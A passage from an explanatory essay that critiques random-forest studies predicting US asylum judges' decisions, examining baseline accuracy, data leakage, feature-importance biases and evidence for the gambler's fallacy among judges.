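| Judge and nationality | 76.4% | 11.4 points | 0.82 |
| Judge, nationality and date | 77.8% | 12.8 points | 0.84 |
| Full model | 81.6% | 16.6 points | 0.88 |

Forests trained without the judge's identity were less accurate. The date alone gave 65% accuracy, no better than guessing the same outcome every time. Nationality and language together gave 70%, and adding the date raised this to 72%. The judge's identity therefore improved accuracy by about 6 points, both on its own and when added to basic facts about the applicant.

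Dunn and colleagues write in their abstract that the model reached 80% accuracy using only the judge's identity and the applicant's nationality. But their results table gives 76.4% for those two inputs, and only the full model passed 80%. In another version of the abstract, they claim 80% accuracy "at the time the case opens" without attributing it to those two inputs.

Even that claim is uncertain, because Daniel Chen, one of the four researchers, later published the same results with a different label on the last row. In the table in *Judicial Analytics and the Great Transformation of American Law* (Chen, 2017), the forest with 82% accuracy is the "full model at case completion", and the accuracy at case opening is 78%. The last row also covers somewhat different cases, because adding the judges' biographies reduced the dataset by about 20%. The safest figure for a first-day forecast is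 therefore 77.8%. A forecast with that accuracy eliminates a little more than a third of the errors of a constant guess, but it would still be wrong in about 26,700 of the 120,500 test cases.

### A judge-only model is a lookup table

In effect, a forest whose only input is the judge's identity learns each judge's past grant rate and predicts a grant if the rate is above 50% and a denial otherwise. A list of judges and their grant rates would give the same predictions. TRAC already publishes such a list, with 639 reports on individual judges in its release covering decisions through fiscal year 2022.

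Suppose three judges each decide 100 cases. Judge A grants 10% of them, Judge B 35% and Judge C 60%. The overall grant rate is 35%, so always predicting denial is right 65% of the time. A table that predicts each judge's more common decision predicts denials for A and B and grants for C. It is right in 90, 65 and 60 of their cases respectively, which is 215 out of 300, or 71.7%.

The table's whole gain over the constant guess comes from Judge C's cases. For Judges A and B, the table makes the same prediction as the constant guess, so it gets the same cases right. This would be true for Judge A whether A granted 1% or 49% of claims.

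Now suppose the three judges grant 1%, 25% and 49%. The gap between the harshest and the most generous is 48 points, almost as large as before. But no judge is above 50%, so the table predicts a denial every time and is right 75% of the time, the same as always guessing denial. An applicant's chances would be 49 times as high before the most generous judge as before the harshest, but someone who looked only at accuracy might conclude that the judge made no difference.

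The AUC does reflect the gap, because it doesn't depend on a 50% cutoff. It is 0.74 for the first set of judges and 0.78 for the second. The first set also nearly matches both results for the real judge-only forest. Many other combinations of grant rates could produce those figures, so we can't infer much from them about how the real judges' rates were spread.

Nationality helps prediction for the same reason. Suppose half of Judge B's applicants are Chinese, and B grants asylum to 60% of them and 10% of the others. B's overall grant rate is still 35%. Grouping cases by both judge and nationality leads to predicting grants for B's Chinese applicants and denials for the rest, which is right in 75% of B's cases instead of 65%. In the real data, applicants from China won 53% of the time, compared with 35% for Colombians, 16% for Haitians, 11% for Guatemalans and 9% for Salvadorans.

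Adding the date raised accuracy by only 1.4 points, but this is weak evidence about change over time. Dunn and colleagues inferred from it that decision patterns by nationality had not changed much over 20 years. However, a judge's grant rate for a nationality could fall from 45% to 5% without changing any prediction, because denial would be the more likely outcome at both rates.

Knowing the judge probably improves predictions partly because it usually indicates where the case is heard. Applicants won 51% of cases in New York, 32% in California and 23% in Florida. A forest that used only what the researchers call the "hearing ID", presumably the hearing location, was 67% accurate. This suggests that location alone could account for about 2 of the 6.5 points gained from the judge's identity.

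In his slides *Judicial Decisions of the European Court of Human Rights discussion*, Chen (2018) applied the constant-guess test to another team's model. He pointed out that the model's average accuracy of 75% was lower than the roughly 80% achieved by always guessing that the court would find a violation. The objection was only partly fair, because the team had balanced its data so that a constant guess would score 50%. Chen's own study clearly passes the test, but by a much smaller margin than a headline figure of 80% might suggest.

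### Predictability as evidence of prejudgment

Dunn and colleagues distinguish two ways judges can differ. One judge may grant asylum more often than another, which is the disparity earlier studies measured. A model may also predict one judge's decisions more accurately than another's. The researchers argue that if the judge's identity and a few coded facts completely determined the outcome, the judge could not be considering anything else about the case. They also found that highly predictable judges tended to hold fewer hearings before deciding, and suggested that these judges might be making "snap or predetermined judgments", perhaps relying on stereotypes because they were short of time.

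A judge with an extreme grant rate is predictable almost by definition. Always guessing "deny" is right 95% of the time for a judge who grants 5% of claims, but only 60% of the time for one who grants 40%. Dunn and colleagues acknowledge that this effect may explain some of the pattern. Their alternative abstract describes highly predictable judges as those who almost always grant or deny asylum.

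A judge can have an extreme grant rate and still consider the evidence in every case. Suppose two judges read all the evidence in the same 100 claims and rank them identically from strongest to weakest. One grants the strongest 5 and the other grants the strongest 40. If the coded facts are unrelated to the strength of a claim, a model can do no better than predict a denial every time, which will be right 95 times for the strict judge and 60 times for the other. The strict judge looks much more predictable, although both weighed the evidence with equal care.

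The number of hearings also follows the grant rate, so it does not provide independent evidence. Chen reports that judges who rarely grant asylum held fewer hearings than judges with middling grant rates, and that judges with higher grant rates held more. A judge who grants 95% of claims is as easy to predict as one who grants 5%, so if predictability reflected a lack of attention, both should hold few hearings. Chen suggests that judges with high grant rates may be gathering information to justify their decisions.

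The link between denials and fewer hearings could have simpler explanations than inattentive judges. A claim can fail early, for example because the applicant missed the filing deadline, whereas a grant normally requires a full hearing on the merits. Judges who deny more claims would then hold fewer hearings on average even if they gave each claim the time it needed. Detention could have a similar effect if detained people's cases move faster and succeed less often. The number of hearings is also an imperfect measure of attention, because postponing a case so that the applicant can find a lawyer adds a hearing in which the judge examines no evidence.

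Predictability varied even among judges with similar grant rates for a given nationality. Suppose two judges each hear equal numbers of affirmative and defensive Chinese claims and grant 40% overall. One grants 75% of the affirmative claims and 5% of the defensive ones, while the other grants 40% of each. A model given the type of claim can correctly predict 85% of the first judge's decisions but only 60% of the second's.

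The first judge may have had more clear-cut cases. Dunn and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because courts assign cases at random, so judges should receive similar mixtures. Their argument is good for judges who served on the same court at the same time, except any with special dockets, but weaker for comparisons across the whole country and 20 years.

Even perfect random assignment would not show which of the two judges is right. The first may be relying on a stereotype about people who apply defensively, or may have correctly noticed that their claims tend to be weaker. Dunn and colleagues accept that country and date should sometimes settle a case, as when a large-scale violent conflict breaks out, but they argue that judges would then be equally predictable, which they are not. This difference could just as well mean that the less predictable judges are failing to recognize conditions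 that ought to decide the case.

The lack of data on the merits of each case weakens every version of the argument. The researchers concede that courts may not record information that explains the decisions, but they think their comparison between judges is still valid because judges who hold more hearings are less predictable. Those judges also tend to grant asylum more often, so their lower predictability does not resolve the problem. A stronger test would check whether the few applicants granted asylum by a strict judge had the best evidence, but hearing records lack the information needed to do this.

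Chen's later account makes the measure harder to interpret. He treats early predictability as a possible sign of indifference to the legally relevant facts, but he also suggests that unpredictability may capture the combined effect of psychological, political and other biases. Either could therefore make a judge look suspect. If the merits of a case are unknown, an unexpected decision could reflect bias or a careful response to the testimony.

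It is still reasonable to ask whether a judge is considering the evidence when that judge denies nearly every claim while colleagues with similar caseloads grant more than half. That concern comes from the grant rates, and a prediction model adds little to it.

### Testing on shuffled cases

Dunn and colleagues split their records at random, so cases from all years appeared in both the training and test sets. The forest could use a judge's decisions from 2006 to predict one from 2005, so the test was easier than a real forecast.

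Cerqua, Letta and Pinto (2024), in *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data*, studied this kind of error using economic data from more than 3,000 US counties. They trained random forests to predict which counties would see a fall in income per person. Forests given information from the year being predicted or later had an average AUC of 0.759, while those limited to earlier information averaged 0.708. For 2009, during the Great Recession, the figures were 0.692 and 0.442, which means the properly tested forests did worse than random guessing.

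These gaps don't apply directly to asylum cases, and the random split accounts for only part of them. But the results for 2009 are relevant because asylum policy can also change abruptly. A random split lets the forest learn about a change from cases decided after it, whereas a real forecast made just before the change would miss it. In the European court study that Chen discussed, average accuracy fell from 75% to about 70% at most when the researchers predicted later cases from earlier ones.

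The right way to split the data depends on the model's purpose. For forecasts, Cerqua and colleagues recommend splitting by time, even though the same counties then appear in both the training and test data, because the goal is to predict those counties' future. A time split also suits applicants who want to know how an established judge will rule. To measure how well a model works for newly appointed judges, researchers would have to keep some judges out of the training data entirely. The judge-only table would be useless for new judges because it would have no past grant rates for them.

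Related records are a separate problem. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) kept only the lead member of each family because judges almost always grant or deny asylum to the whole family. They also counted several applications from one person on the same day as a single decision. Dunn and colleagues note that the raw data contained multiple records for some cases, but do not say whether they combined family members' records.

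If the random split did not keep families together, it would often have put a mother in the training set and her son in the test set. When one member of a family of two is in the test set, there is an 80% chance that the other is in the training set. For a family of three, the chance that at least one other member is there is 96%. The judge, nationality and date of notice together could nearly identify the family, so the forest could predict the outcome the relative received. This would inflate the results for models that use the date but hardly affect the judge-only model, whose predictions depend on each judge's average over many cases.

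### Advice for applicants, clinics and judges

The model's most obvious use is to tell applicants their chances. For this, a probability would be more useful than a yes-or-no prediction, and an overall accuracy of 78% reveals little about any one person. In slides on the European court study, Chen warns that predictions work on easy cases. An applicant whose judge denies 97% of claims can learn that from TRAC's reports, while one whose judge grants about half would get little help from either the reports or the model. A low score could also harm an applicant with strong evidence by leading them to give up, because the model has no information about that evidence.

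Dunn and colleagues also propose that university and charitable law clinics, which have far more potential clients than they can help, could estimate each person's chance of winning before offering assistance. They hope clinics would use the estimates to suggest ways of improving the odds. But a clinic might instead turn away the people with the lowest estimates. Since the estimates depend heavily on the judge and the applicant's nationality, these would often be people who had drawn a harsh judge or came from a country whose applicants usually lose.

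Choosing clients by their predicted chance of winning would be a poor use of a clinic's time. Suppose a lawyer would raise one applicant's chance from 60% to 70% and another's from 10% to 30%. The second applicant would benefit twice as much, despite being less likely to win. A clinic needs to know how much difference its help would make, which the model was not designed to estimate. If clinics followed the scores, the people they turned away would lose more often, and a model trained on the new records would give similar applicants even lower scores.

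Another proposal is a simplified model that would show applicants which court offers the best chance, so they could consider moving to its area. Grant rates differ widely between courts, but a court's high rate may reflect the people who already live there, their lawyers or the kinds of claims they bring, and a newcomer would not gain those advantages by moving. Moving would also be easier for people with money and relatives elsewhere, so the tool might replace some of the luck in asylum outcomes with an advantage for the better off.

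Judges could enter the basic facts of a case and see how they would probably decide it, based on their own past decisions. This could help a judge notice a habit, such as denying nearly all claims from one country. It cannot show whether the habit is wrong. Chen stresses that an accurate model of past decisions will reproduce the biases in them. *Promises and pitfalls of artificial intelligence for legal applications* argues that prediction systems should not make decisions or give final recommendations to the person deciding. A judge who saw a 12% chance of a grant before the hearing might give the applicant less of a chance to prove the number wrong. Showing the prediction only after the ruling would avoid that risk and still let the judge look for patterns.

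## The random forest trained on 492,903 hearings

While Dunn and colleagues tried to forecast outcomes on the day a case opened, Chen and Eagel used information from as late as the hearing, including the hour it began and how the judge had decided the previous five cases. They report that their random forest classified 82% of cases correctly by 2013, though that figure applies to a single year. They also conclude that past trends and the judge's characteristics, which "may seem unfair", drove most decisions, but they base this on feature importance scores, which don't measure how much anything influenced a judge.

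### What went into the forest

The hearings ran from 1981 to 2013 and involved 441 judges at 336 locations. The researchers combined court records from TRAC with judges' biographies, government weather data and news data from Bloomberg. They sorted the resulting 137 features into six groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Case | nationality, lawyer, type of application, family size, time of hearing |
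| Court | hearing location, zip code, number of families with hearings that day |
| Judge | ID number, gender, law school, earlier career, president at appointment |
| Trend | judge's average grant rate, grants in the previous five decisions, year |
| News | how often news reports used words such as "refugee" and "genocide" |
| Weather | temperature, snow, cloud cover |

The appendix to a longer version of Chen and Eagel's paper defines about 90 features. Most of the model's other features are presumably flags that marked missing values. These flags let a tree separate real values from the constants that replaced missing ones, but they can also add information. If a judge's biography was missing, for example, the flag would appear in all of that judge's cases and help identify the judge.

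Starting in 1986, the researchers trained a new forest each year on all earlier cases. But some features contained information from later years, which partly defeated the purpose of splitting the data by time.

### How often the forest was right

Chen and Eagel published a confusion matrix, a table that compares the predictions with the actual decisions.

| | Judge granted | Judge denied | Total |
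|---|---|---|---|
| Forest predicted a grant | 94,465 | 78,067 | 172,532 |
| Forest predicted a denial | 30,009 | 290,362 | 320,371 |
| Total | 124,474 | 368,429 | 492,903 |

The following percentages are calculated from these counts and do not appear in the paper. The forest was right in 384,827 cases, or 78.1%. Always predicting a denial would have been right in 74.7%, so the forest was 3.3 percentage points more accurate and made about 13% fewer errors. The 82% is higher because it covers only 2013. It should be compared with the share of denials in that year, which may have differed from 74.7% because grant rates changed over time.

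Accuracy alone understates how useful the forest was. It correctly identified 75.9% of grants and 78.8% of denials, whereas always guessing "deny" would identify no grants. Its main weakness was that it predicted grants in 35% of cases, although judges granted only 25%. As a result, 90.6% of its predicted denials were correct, but only 54.8% of its predicted grants were.

The paper doesn't explain why the forest predicted so many grants. Judges may have become stricter since the years covered by the training data. The researchers may also have given grants extra weight in training, but they say only that they considered something similar. In the longer version, they suggest that if judges consulted a model, wrongly predicting a denial would be the worse error, because it could contribute to sending someone back into danger. If applicants consulted it, wrongly predicting a grant might be worse,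 because it would give them false hope.

The paper's text also contradicts its table. In the table, the forest misclassified 24.1% of applicants who won asylum and 21.2% of those who lost, but the text claims it did better on those who won, after adjusting for the numbers of grants and denials. The table covers all 492,903 hearings, even though the dataset starts in 1981 and the yearly forecasts start in 1986. The researchers don't say how they classified the hearings before 1986.

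The overall figures also don't show how accuracy changed over time. The early forests did very poorly on granted claims. Later ones did much better on grants but steadily worse on denials. The researchers took the improvement on grants as evidence of learning, but at least part of it may have come from predicting grants more often rather than from getting better at telling strong claims from weak ones.

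### The errors blamed on Zaire

Accuracy dipped in the mid-2000s. Chen and Eagel traced about 40% of their model's errors to applicants from Zaire, which became the Democratic Republic of the Congo in 1997, at one New York hearing location in the early 2000s. They suggested that the Second Congo War (1998–2003) might explain the errors.

A calculation that does not appear in the paper makes this very unlikely. The confusion matrix contains 108,076 errors, and 40% of that is about 43,000, so this one country must have had at least that many cases. In the similar dataset that Dunn and colleagues used, only China had more than 43,000 cases nationwide, with 107,964. Haiti was next with 42,013, followed by El Salvador with 41,626.

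Official counts make Zaire even less plausible. The Executive Office for Immigration Review's *Immigration Courts FY 2005 Asylum Statistics* (2008) lists 10 grants and denials nationwide for people from Zaire, 77 for the Democratic Republic of the Congo and 152 for "Congo". The agency's *Immigration Courts FY 2003 Asylum Statistics* (2008) lists 70 and 282 for the last two. At that combined 2003 rate, deciding 43,000 such claims would take more than 120 years.

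Perhaps the researchers meant 40% of the errors from the early 2000s only. *Refugee Roulette* counted 140,428 grants and denials between January 2000 and August 2004. If the forest misclassified these at its overall error rate of 22%, it would have made about 31,000 errors. 40% of those is about 12,000, still far more than the number of Congolese cases.

Chinese applicants could account for 12,000 errors. TRAC counted 24,164 decisions on Chinese applicants with lawyers in New York, about three-quarters of its national total for China. Denial rates among the 34 New York judges in that count ranged from 7.3% to 92.8%. In the agency's alphabetical list of nationalities for 2005, China is 42nd and Zaire is third from last. This is only weak evidence that Chen and Eagel matched number 44 to the wrong country, because their data may have used a different numbering.

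If the country was China, a change in how judges recorded grants could have caused some of the errors. The law capped how many people could win asylum each year because of forced abortion or sterilization, so judges made many Chinese grants conditional on a place becoming available. The *Immigration Courts FY 2001 Asylum Statistics* (2005) shows 638 full grants, 2,039 conditional grants and 3,409 denials for China. In 2003 there were 3,138 full grants, 467 conditional grants and 4,593 denials. The grant rate was 44% in both years if conditional grants count, but it rose from 10% to 38% if they don't. Such a jump would have made a forest trained on earlier years less accurate. This is a guess, but anyone with the original file could check it by looking up nationality 44.

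### How software calculates a feature's importance

The claim about unfair features depends on importance scores, which summarize how much a forest relied on each input. In most software, the default score uses Gini impurity, a measure of how mixed the outcomes are in a group of cases. Each time a tree splits on a feature, the program adds the resulting drop in impurity, weighted by the share of cases in the group, to that feature's total. It combines the totals across all trees and often rescales them to sum to one, as *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) describes.

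The decision tree built earlier from ten invented cases shows how this works. It started with an impurity of 0.48 and ended with none.

| Split | Cases in the group | Weighted drop in impurity | Feature credited |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cases, by judge | 10 | 0.163 | Judge |
| Judge A's cases, by lawyer | 4 | 0.150 | Lawyer |
| Judge B's cases, by country | 6 | 0.033 | Country |
| Judge B's cases from country X, by lawyer | 3 | 0.133 | Lawyer |

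After rescaling, the importances are 59% for the lawyer column, 34% for the judge and 7% for the country. The judge column gave the best single split, but the lawyer column scored higher because the tree used it twice. Almost half of the lawyer column's score comes from a split of three cases, one of which might have been a fluke.

Permutation importance is the main alternative. The program shuffles one column at random, so each case receives some other case's value, and measures how much accuracy falls. If shuffling the judge column lowered accuracy from 80% to 74%, the judge's importance would be 6 percentage points. The program normally tests each tree on the cases its bootstrap sample left out, so patterns that exist only in the training data don't raise a feature's importance.

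Chen and Eagel don't specify how they calculated their weights, but the weights add up to nearly one, which suggests the impurity method. At the end of 2012, the trend group had a weight of 0.49, case information 0.20, judge information 0.11, court information and news 0.07 each, and weather 0.02. These total 0.96, and rounding alone doesn't explain the missing 0.04. Rows labeled "Other" hold more than half of the weight, which makes the published table hard to interpret. The longer version of the paper breaks down some of these rows.

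Even a correctly calculated importance score has no agreed meaning. Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased variable importance for random forests*, points out that theory does not define what these scores should estimate, even for a simple linear model. The two methods can also rank the same features very differently.

### Features with many values score too high

In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) tested the scores on simulated data. Each dataset had 120 cases, an outcome decided by a simulated coin toss, and five features unrelated to the outcome. One feature was continuous, and the others had 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. An unbiased method would have given all five the same low score, but over 1,000 simulations, impurity importance was strongly biased toward the continuous feature and those with many categories.

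The researchers then made the outcome depend on the two-category feature, with a 30% chance of being positive in one category and 70% in the other. Impurity importance still failed to identify it. Permutation importance ranked it first in about 95% of simulations, but in only 23% when the chances were 45% and 55%, which is barely better than picking one of the five features at random.

The bias arises because the program tries every possible split and keeps the best. A feature with two categories can split the cases in only one way. Four unordered categories allow seven splits, and 20 allow 524,287. With so many attempts, one will probably look useful by chance. Bootstrap sampling makes this worse because it duplicates some cases and omits others, which exaggerates accidental patterns. Strobl and colleagues therefore recommended choosing the feature with a statistical test before searching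 for the best split, and drawing samples without replacement.

Loecher trained a forest on data about Titanic passengers to predict survival from sex, age, ticket class and passenger ID, which is just a number assigned to each person. By impurity importance, the ID ranked third of the four, even after he shuffled the numbers. Permutation importance did not overrate the ID. Loecher regards the problem as overfitting. Averaging many trees protects a forest's predictions from flukes in the training data, but not its impurity scores. He proposed calculating the drop in impurity partly or entirely on cases not used to train each tree. He showed in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) that several corrections by other researchers rely on the same idea.

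Nobody has completely solved the problem. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) studies SHAP, a popular method that divides each prediction among the features, and proposes a score that penalizes features whose importance is unstable. This reduces the scores of useless features with many values, but the paper does not claim to remove the bias entirely.

The judge's average grant rate, which can take many values, had a weight of 0.179, while having a lawyer, a yes-or-no feature, had a weight of 0.02. That low weight doesn't mean that lawyers made little difference. In *Refugee Roulette*, applicants with a lawyer won almost three times as often as those without one. Similarly, the judge's gender had a weight of 0.004, although female judges granted 45% of claims in Chen and Eagel's data and male judges granted 30%.

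The bias probably does not account for most of the average's weight. With hundreds of thousands of cases, chance patterns have little effect on the first few splits of a tree. They matter more near the bottom, where Chen and Eagel kept dividing the cases into groups as small as 25. Dunn and colleagues also showed, with their judge-only forest, that a judge's past grant rate helps predict future decisions.

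### How the judge's identity gets into other features

Other features also carried information about the judge and were easier for the forest to use, so the judge ID number's weight of only 0.007 does not necessarily mean that the judge hardly mattered.

The judge ID appears to be an arbitrary code number, and trees split numbers at a threshold. Suppose Judges 1, 2, 3 and 4 each decide 100 cases and grant 10%, 80%, 15% and 70% of them. No single threshold on the ID can separate the two generous judges from the two harsh ones. The best split, between Judge 1 and the rest, lowers impurity by 0.08. If the data also list each judge's average grant rate, a threshold of 50% separates the two pairs and lowers impurity by 0.20. The program will therefore split on the average, and the reduction will be credited to the "trend" group.

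Replacing a feature that has many categories with the average outcome in each category is a standard technique in machine learning. Prokhorenkova, Gusev and colleagues (2017) recommend it in *CatBoost* because a threshold on that average can produce the best possible two-way split of the training data. A judge's average grant rate is therefore a more convenient version of the judge's ID, and it makes little sense to call one "judge information" and the other a "trend".

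The averages also contained information about the applicant. The appendix to the longer version of Chen and Eagel's paper defines the judge's grant rate for people of the same nationality who applied in the same way (affirmatively or defensively), and a narrower version limited to the same court and year. It lists no simple average for each judge. These rates appear to be the two features with weights of 0.179 and 0.14. Together they make up about two-thirds of the trend group's weight, although only the narrower one reflects change over time.

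Biographical details can also identify a judge, because with only 441 judges, a law school, graduation year and year of appointment together will often match just one person. A split on any of these features may therefore reflect that person's record rather than an effect of the school or the year.

The number of grants in a judge's previous five decisions can also reveal how readily that judge grants asylum. Suppose one judge grants 5% of claims and another grants 70%, they hear equal numbers of cases, and no decision affects the next. The strict judge's previous five decisions will all be denials 77% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the generous judge. A forest trained without the judges' identities would predict about a 5% chance of a grant after five denials and 70% after five grants. Earlier decisions would seem to influence later ones even though they didn't. Chen and Eagel suggest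 that the pattern in their data might reflect learning, habit or taste. Stable differences in taste would be enough to produce it. Finding out whether one decision influences the next requires a different kind of study, which the next section covers.

### How correlated features share credit

When several features contain the same information, it is hard to tell from their importance scores which one matters. Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2008), in *Conditional variable importance for random forests*, simulated an outcome that depended on some of 12 features. Four of the features were closely correlated, including one that had no effect of its own. When the program had several candidates for a tree's first split, it picked that feature more often than uncorrelated features with some of the largest effects, because it was correlated with features that did affect the outcome.

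*Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting* (Fröhlich, Durst and Behr, 2025) reports an even more misleading result from simulated data. The outcome depended on two features plus random noise. Three other features had no effect, but each was strongly correlated with both of the real causes, which were less strongly correlated with each other. Over 1,000 simulations, the three features with no effect had the highest average impurity scores. The averages in the asylum data combine information about the judge, the applicant's nationality and the type of application, so their scores may also include importance that belongs to any of these.

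Permutation importance has the opposite problem. If the program shuffles the judge's ID but leaves the judge's average and biography in place, the forest can still use those, and accuracy hardly falls. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2026) found this in data on wheat seeds in *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests*. A seed's compactness helps to identify its variety, but its importance was almost zero because the data also contained area and perimeter, from which compactness is calculated. Shuffling can also create impossible cases, as *TRIP* (2025) discusses. In the asylum data, it could assign a Miami judge's ID to a New York hearing while keeping the New York judge's biography.

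Zhou and colleagues propose removing a feature together with everything correlated with it, then adding back only that feature and measuring the gain in accuracy. Researchers could run a similar test on the asylum data by training one forest with every feature that reveals the judge and another with none of them. Some overlap would remain, because the court's location also narrows down who the judge is. Dunn and colleagues' results allow a rough version of this comparison. Their forest was 72% accurate with nationality, language and date, and 78% accurate when the judge's identity replaced language. That gap of about 6 points is a clearer measure of the judge's contribution to prediction than any of the importance weights.

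### Averages that included the future

The judge's average grant rate excluded the current case but included later ones, which contradicts the statement in Chen and Eagel's abstract that they used only data available up to the decision date. For example, on a new judge's first day, a forecaster would have no past decisions by that judge, but the forest used an average of the judge's later decisions.

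Leaving the current case out of an average can reveal that case's outcome. Suppose a judge decides five similar claims and grants two. The average of the other four is 25% for each granted claim and 50% for each denied one, so someone who knew how the average was calculated could work out every decision from it. Prokhorenkova and colleagues show that a model can exploit this pattern to classify its training data perfectly. The asylum forest did not exploit it fully, since it was wrong in 22% of cases, but the narrow groups used for the averages made some leakage of this kind possible.

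Other features in the appendix raise similar doubts. One records whether the judge ruled orally or in writing, which nobody can know for certain before the ruling. The appendix also describes the judge's daily caseload as the number of cases "granted asylum" that day. If that description is accurate, the feature included the outcome of the current case. The paper's main text describes it as the number of cases heard, so the appendix may be wrong.

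When the researchers removed the forward-looking trend features, accuracy averaged 79% over the whole period. The original model's 82% is for 2013 only, so the 3-point difference doesn't measure how much the features helped. Comparing 79% with the original model's 78.1% over all cases isn't reliable either, because it would imply that removing information made the forecasts better.

This odd result probably arises because the two figures weight the years differently. If a model is right 90% of the time in a year with 1,000 cases and 75% of the time in a year with 9,000, its yearly accuracies average 82.5%, but it classifies only 76.5% of all the cases correctly. The researchers would have to report both models' accuracy on the same cases to show what the forward-looking features contributed.

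Removing the two averages also changed the other weights. The trend group fell from 0.49 to 0.27, and judge information rose from 0.11 to 0.20. Much of this change is automatic and doesn't show that the forest began to rely on different features, because the weights have a fixed total and removing some features raises the weights of the rest. The two averages had a combined weight of 0.319, and the middle column below shows what the weights would have been if removing them had increased every other weight by the same proportion.

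| Group | Original weight | Expected from rescaling alone | Reported after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Trend | 0.49 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Judge | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| News | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Court | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Weather | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The reported weights are close to those expected from rescaling, although the weight of judge information rose somewhat more. The weight of the previous five decisions rose from 0.058 to 0.09, which rescaling also explains. Nationality is the main exception. Its weight rose from 0.024 to 0.10, whereas rescaling alone would have raised it to only about 0.04. The published paper calls this a fivefold increase and the longer version a tenfold one, but it is about fourfold. The most likely explanation is that the weight previously given to the averages by judge and nationality included the effect of differences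 between countries.

### Why a 49% weight does not mean 49% unfairness

Chen and Eagel contrast the trend and judge groups, whose weights total 0.60, with case, court and news information, which has about a third of the total weight. These weights do not show that 60% of an asylum decision depends on things that should not matter, though a reader could easily conclude that.

In a court where every judge applied the law in the same way, the judges might grant 80% of claims from one country and 10% from another because people from the first country had stronger evidence of persecution. Each judge's average for the applicant's nationality would then be close to 80% or 10%, and it would predict outcomes about as well as the nationality itself. A forest could give most of the weight to these averages, which would count as a "trend" under the paper's categories even though the judges did not differ.

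The weights also describe only the forest's splits, not everything that determined the decisions. They add up to about one whether the forest predicts well or badly. If every judge decided cases by tossing a coin, a forest trained on the results would still find accidental patterns and assign weights to the features, and a trend group might well receive 49%. The real forest did better than that, but it made only 13% fewer errors than always guessing "deny".

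A high score also does not show that a feature caused anything. Strobl and colleagues give the example of hospitals where more patients have complications after surgery and more patients die. The complications seem to explain the deaths, but the link disappears in comparisons of equally ill patients, because hospitals that treat sicker patients have more of both. A judge's low average grant rate may likewise reflect the applicants who come before that judge rather than unusual strictness.

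To judge whether a decision was unfair, a researcher would need to know what evidence the applicant presented and how the judge assessed it. The asylum forest's 137 features don't include this information, but records of that kind exist for some other immigration decisions. In *ImmigrationReason*, Afsharrad (2026) used large language models to extract the reasoning from 12,375 appeal decisions on employment-based visas. The resulting dataset shows which legal requirements the appeals office thought each person had met. It also quotes nearly 9,000 criticisms of specific mistakes by the officers who made the original decisions, such as ignoring evidence or demanding proof that the law does not require.

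## Claims that weather, football and the previous case sway judges

Chen and Eagel suggested that local weather might affect an asylum seeker's chances and that a judge's rulings are related to the ones just before. Importance scores can't show whether either suggestion is right. Economists have tried to test such claims more directly by comparing the same judge's decisions under different conditions, such as on hot and cool days. Courts set most hearing dates long in advance, so the weather on the day should be unrelated to the strength of the claims.

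Chen and Loecher (2019), in *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning*, point out that gaps between judges could exist even if every judge consistently applied his or her own view of the law. Even a small effect of weather, football or the previous case would be a different problem, because a judge who grants fewer claims after a football defeat, for example, isn't applying any view consistently.

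### Denials after grants

The gambler's fallacy is the belief that streaks are unlikely in random sequences, so that after several heads a coin is more likely to land on tails. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with two sequences of 21 coin flips. The sequence people might imagine has no run longer than two, while the real one includes five heads in a row and five tails in a row. A judge who thinks this way may expect strong and weak claims to alternate, and may be more skeptical of a claim after granting the previous one.

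In a study of the gambler's fallacy published in the Quarterly Journal of Economics in 2016, Chen and colleagues found that after asylum judges, loan officers and baseball umpires decided one way, they became less likely to decide the same way the next time.

The slides for *Mood and the Malleability of Moral Reasoning* also cover the earlier research and list the controls for asylum judges. The analysis used only decisions made within a day or a weekend of the judge's previous one. It controlled for the time of day, a gradual trend in each judge's grant rate, and the number of grants in the previous five decisions, both by the judge and in the city. The judge's own number of recent grants is the most important control. Suppose a judge has granted two of the last five claims. The analysis in effect compares cases where the latest of the five was a grant with cases where it was a denial. If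 the judge's grant rate is steady and earlier decisions don't affect later ones, the order should make no difference.

Chen writes in *Can AI Improve Asylum Decision-Making?* that the fallacy reverses "up to 5%" of decisions, but doesn't specify which of the three groups the figure describes. At 5%, a judge who would otherwise grant half of all claims would grant about 45% after a grant and about 55% after a denial. The effect was stronger after longer streaks, when consecutive cases were similar or close together in time, and among decision-makers who were less experienced or had more moderate approval rates.

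The pattern may have a cause other than judges misunderstanding chance. Chen and colleagues considered quotas, learning and a wish to treat all parties fairly, and found that these explanations fit the evidence less well. They could not completely rule out a contrast effect, in which an ordinary claim looks weak because the judge has just heard a very strong one. Either way, an applicant's chances would depend partly on the previous case.

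### Why a forest can find the opposite

Chen and Eagel found the opposite pattern, with grants more likely after recent grants. Steady differences between judges can produce that pattern on their own, so both findings can be true.

Suppose Judge A grants 20% of claims and Judge B grants 80%. Each decides 1,000 cases, and neither is influenced by the previous one.

| | Grants after a grant | Grants after a denial |
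|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 40 of 200 (20%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| Judge B | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Both together | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 320 of 1,000 (32%) |

In the pooled data, a grant seems to more than double the chance of another grant, because most cases that follow a grant belong to Judge B. Comparing each judge's decisions with that judge's own grant rate removes the pattern.

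Pooling can even hide a real effect in the opposite direction. Suppose both judges commit the gambler's fallacy, so that Judge A grants 16% of claims after a grant and 21% after a denial, while Judge B grants 79% and 84%. Their overall rates are still 20% and 80%. The pooled grant rate is 66% after a grant and 34% after a denial, although each judge is 5 percentage points less likely to grant a claim after a grant than after a denial.

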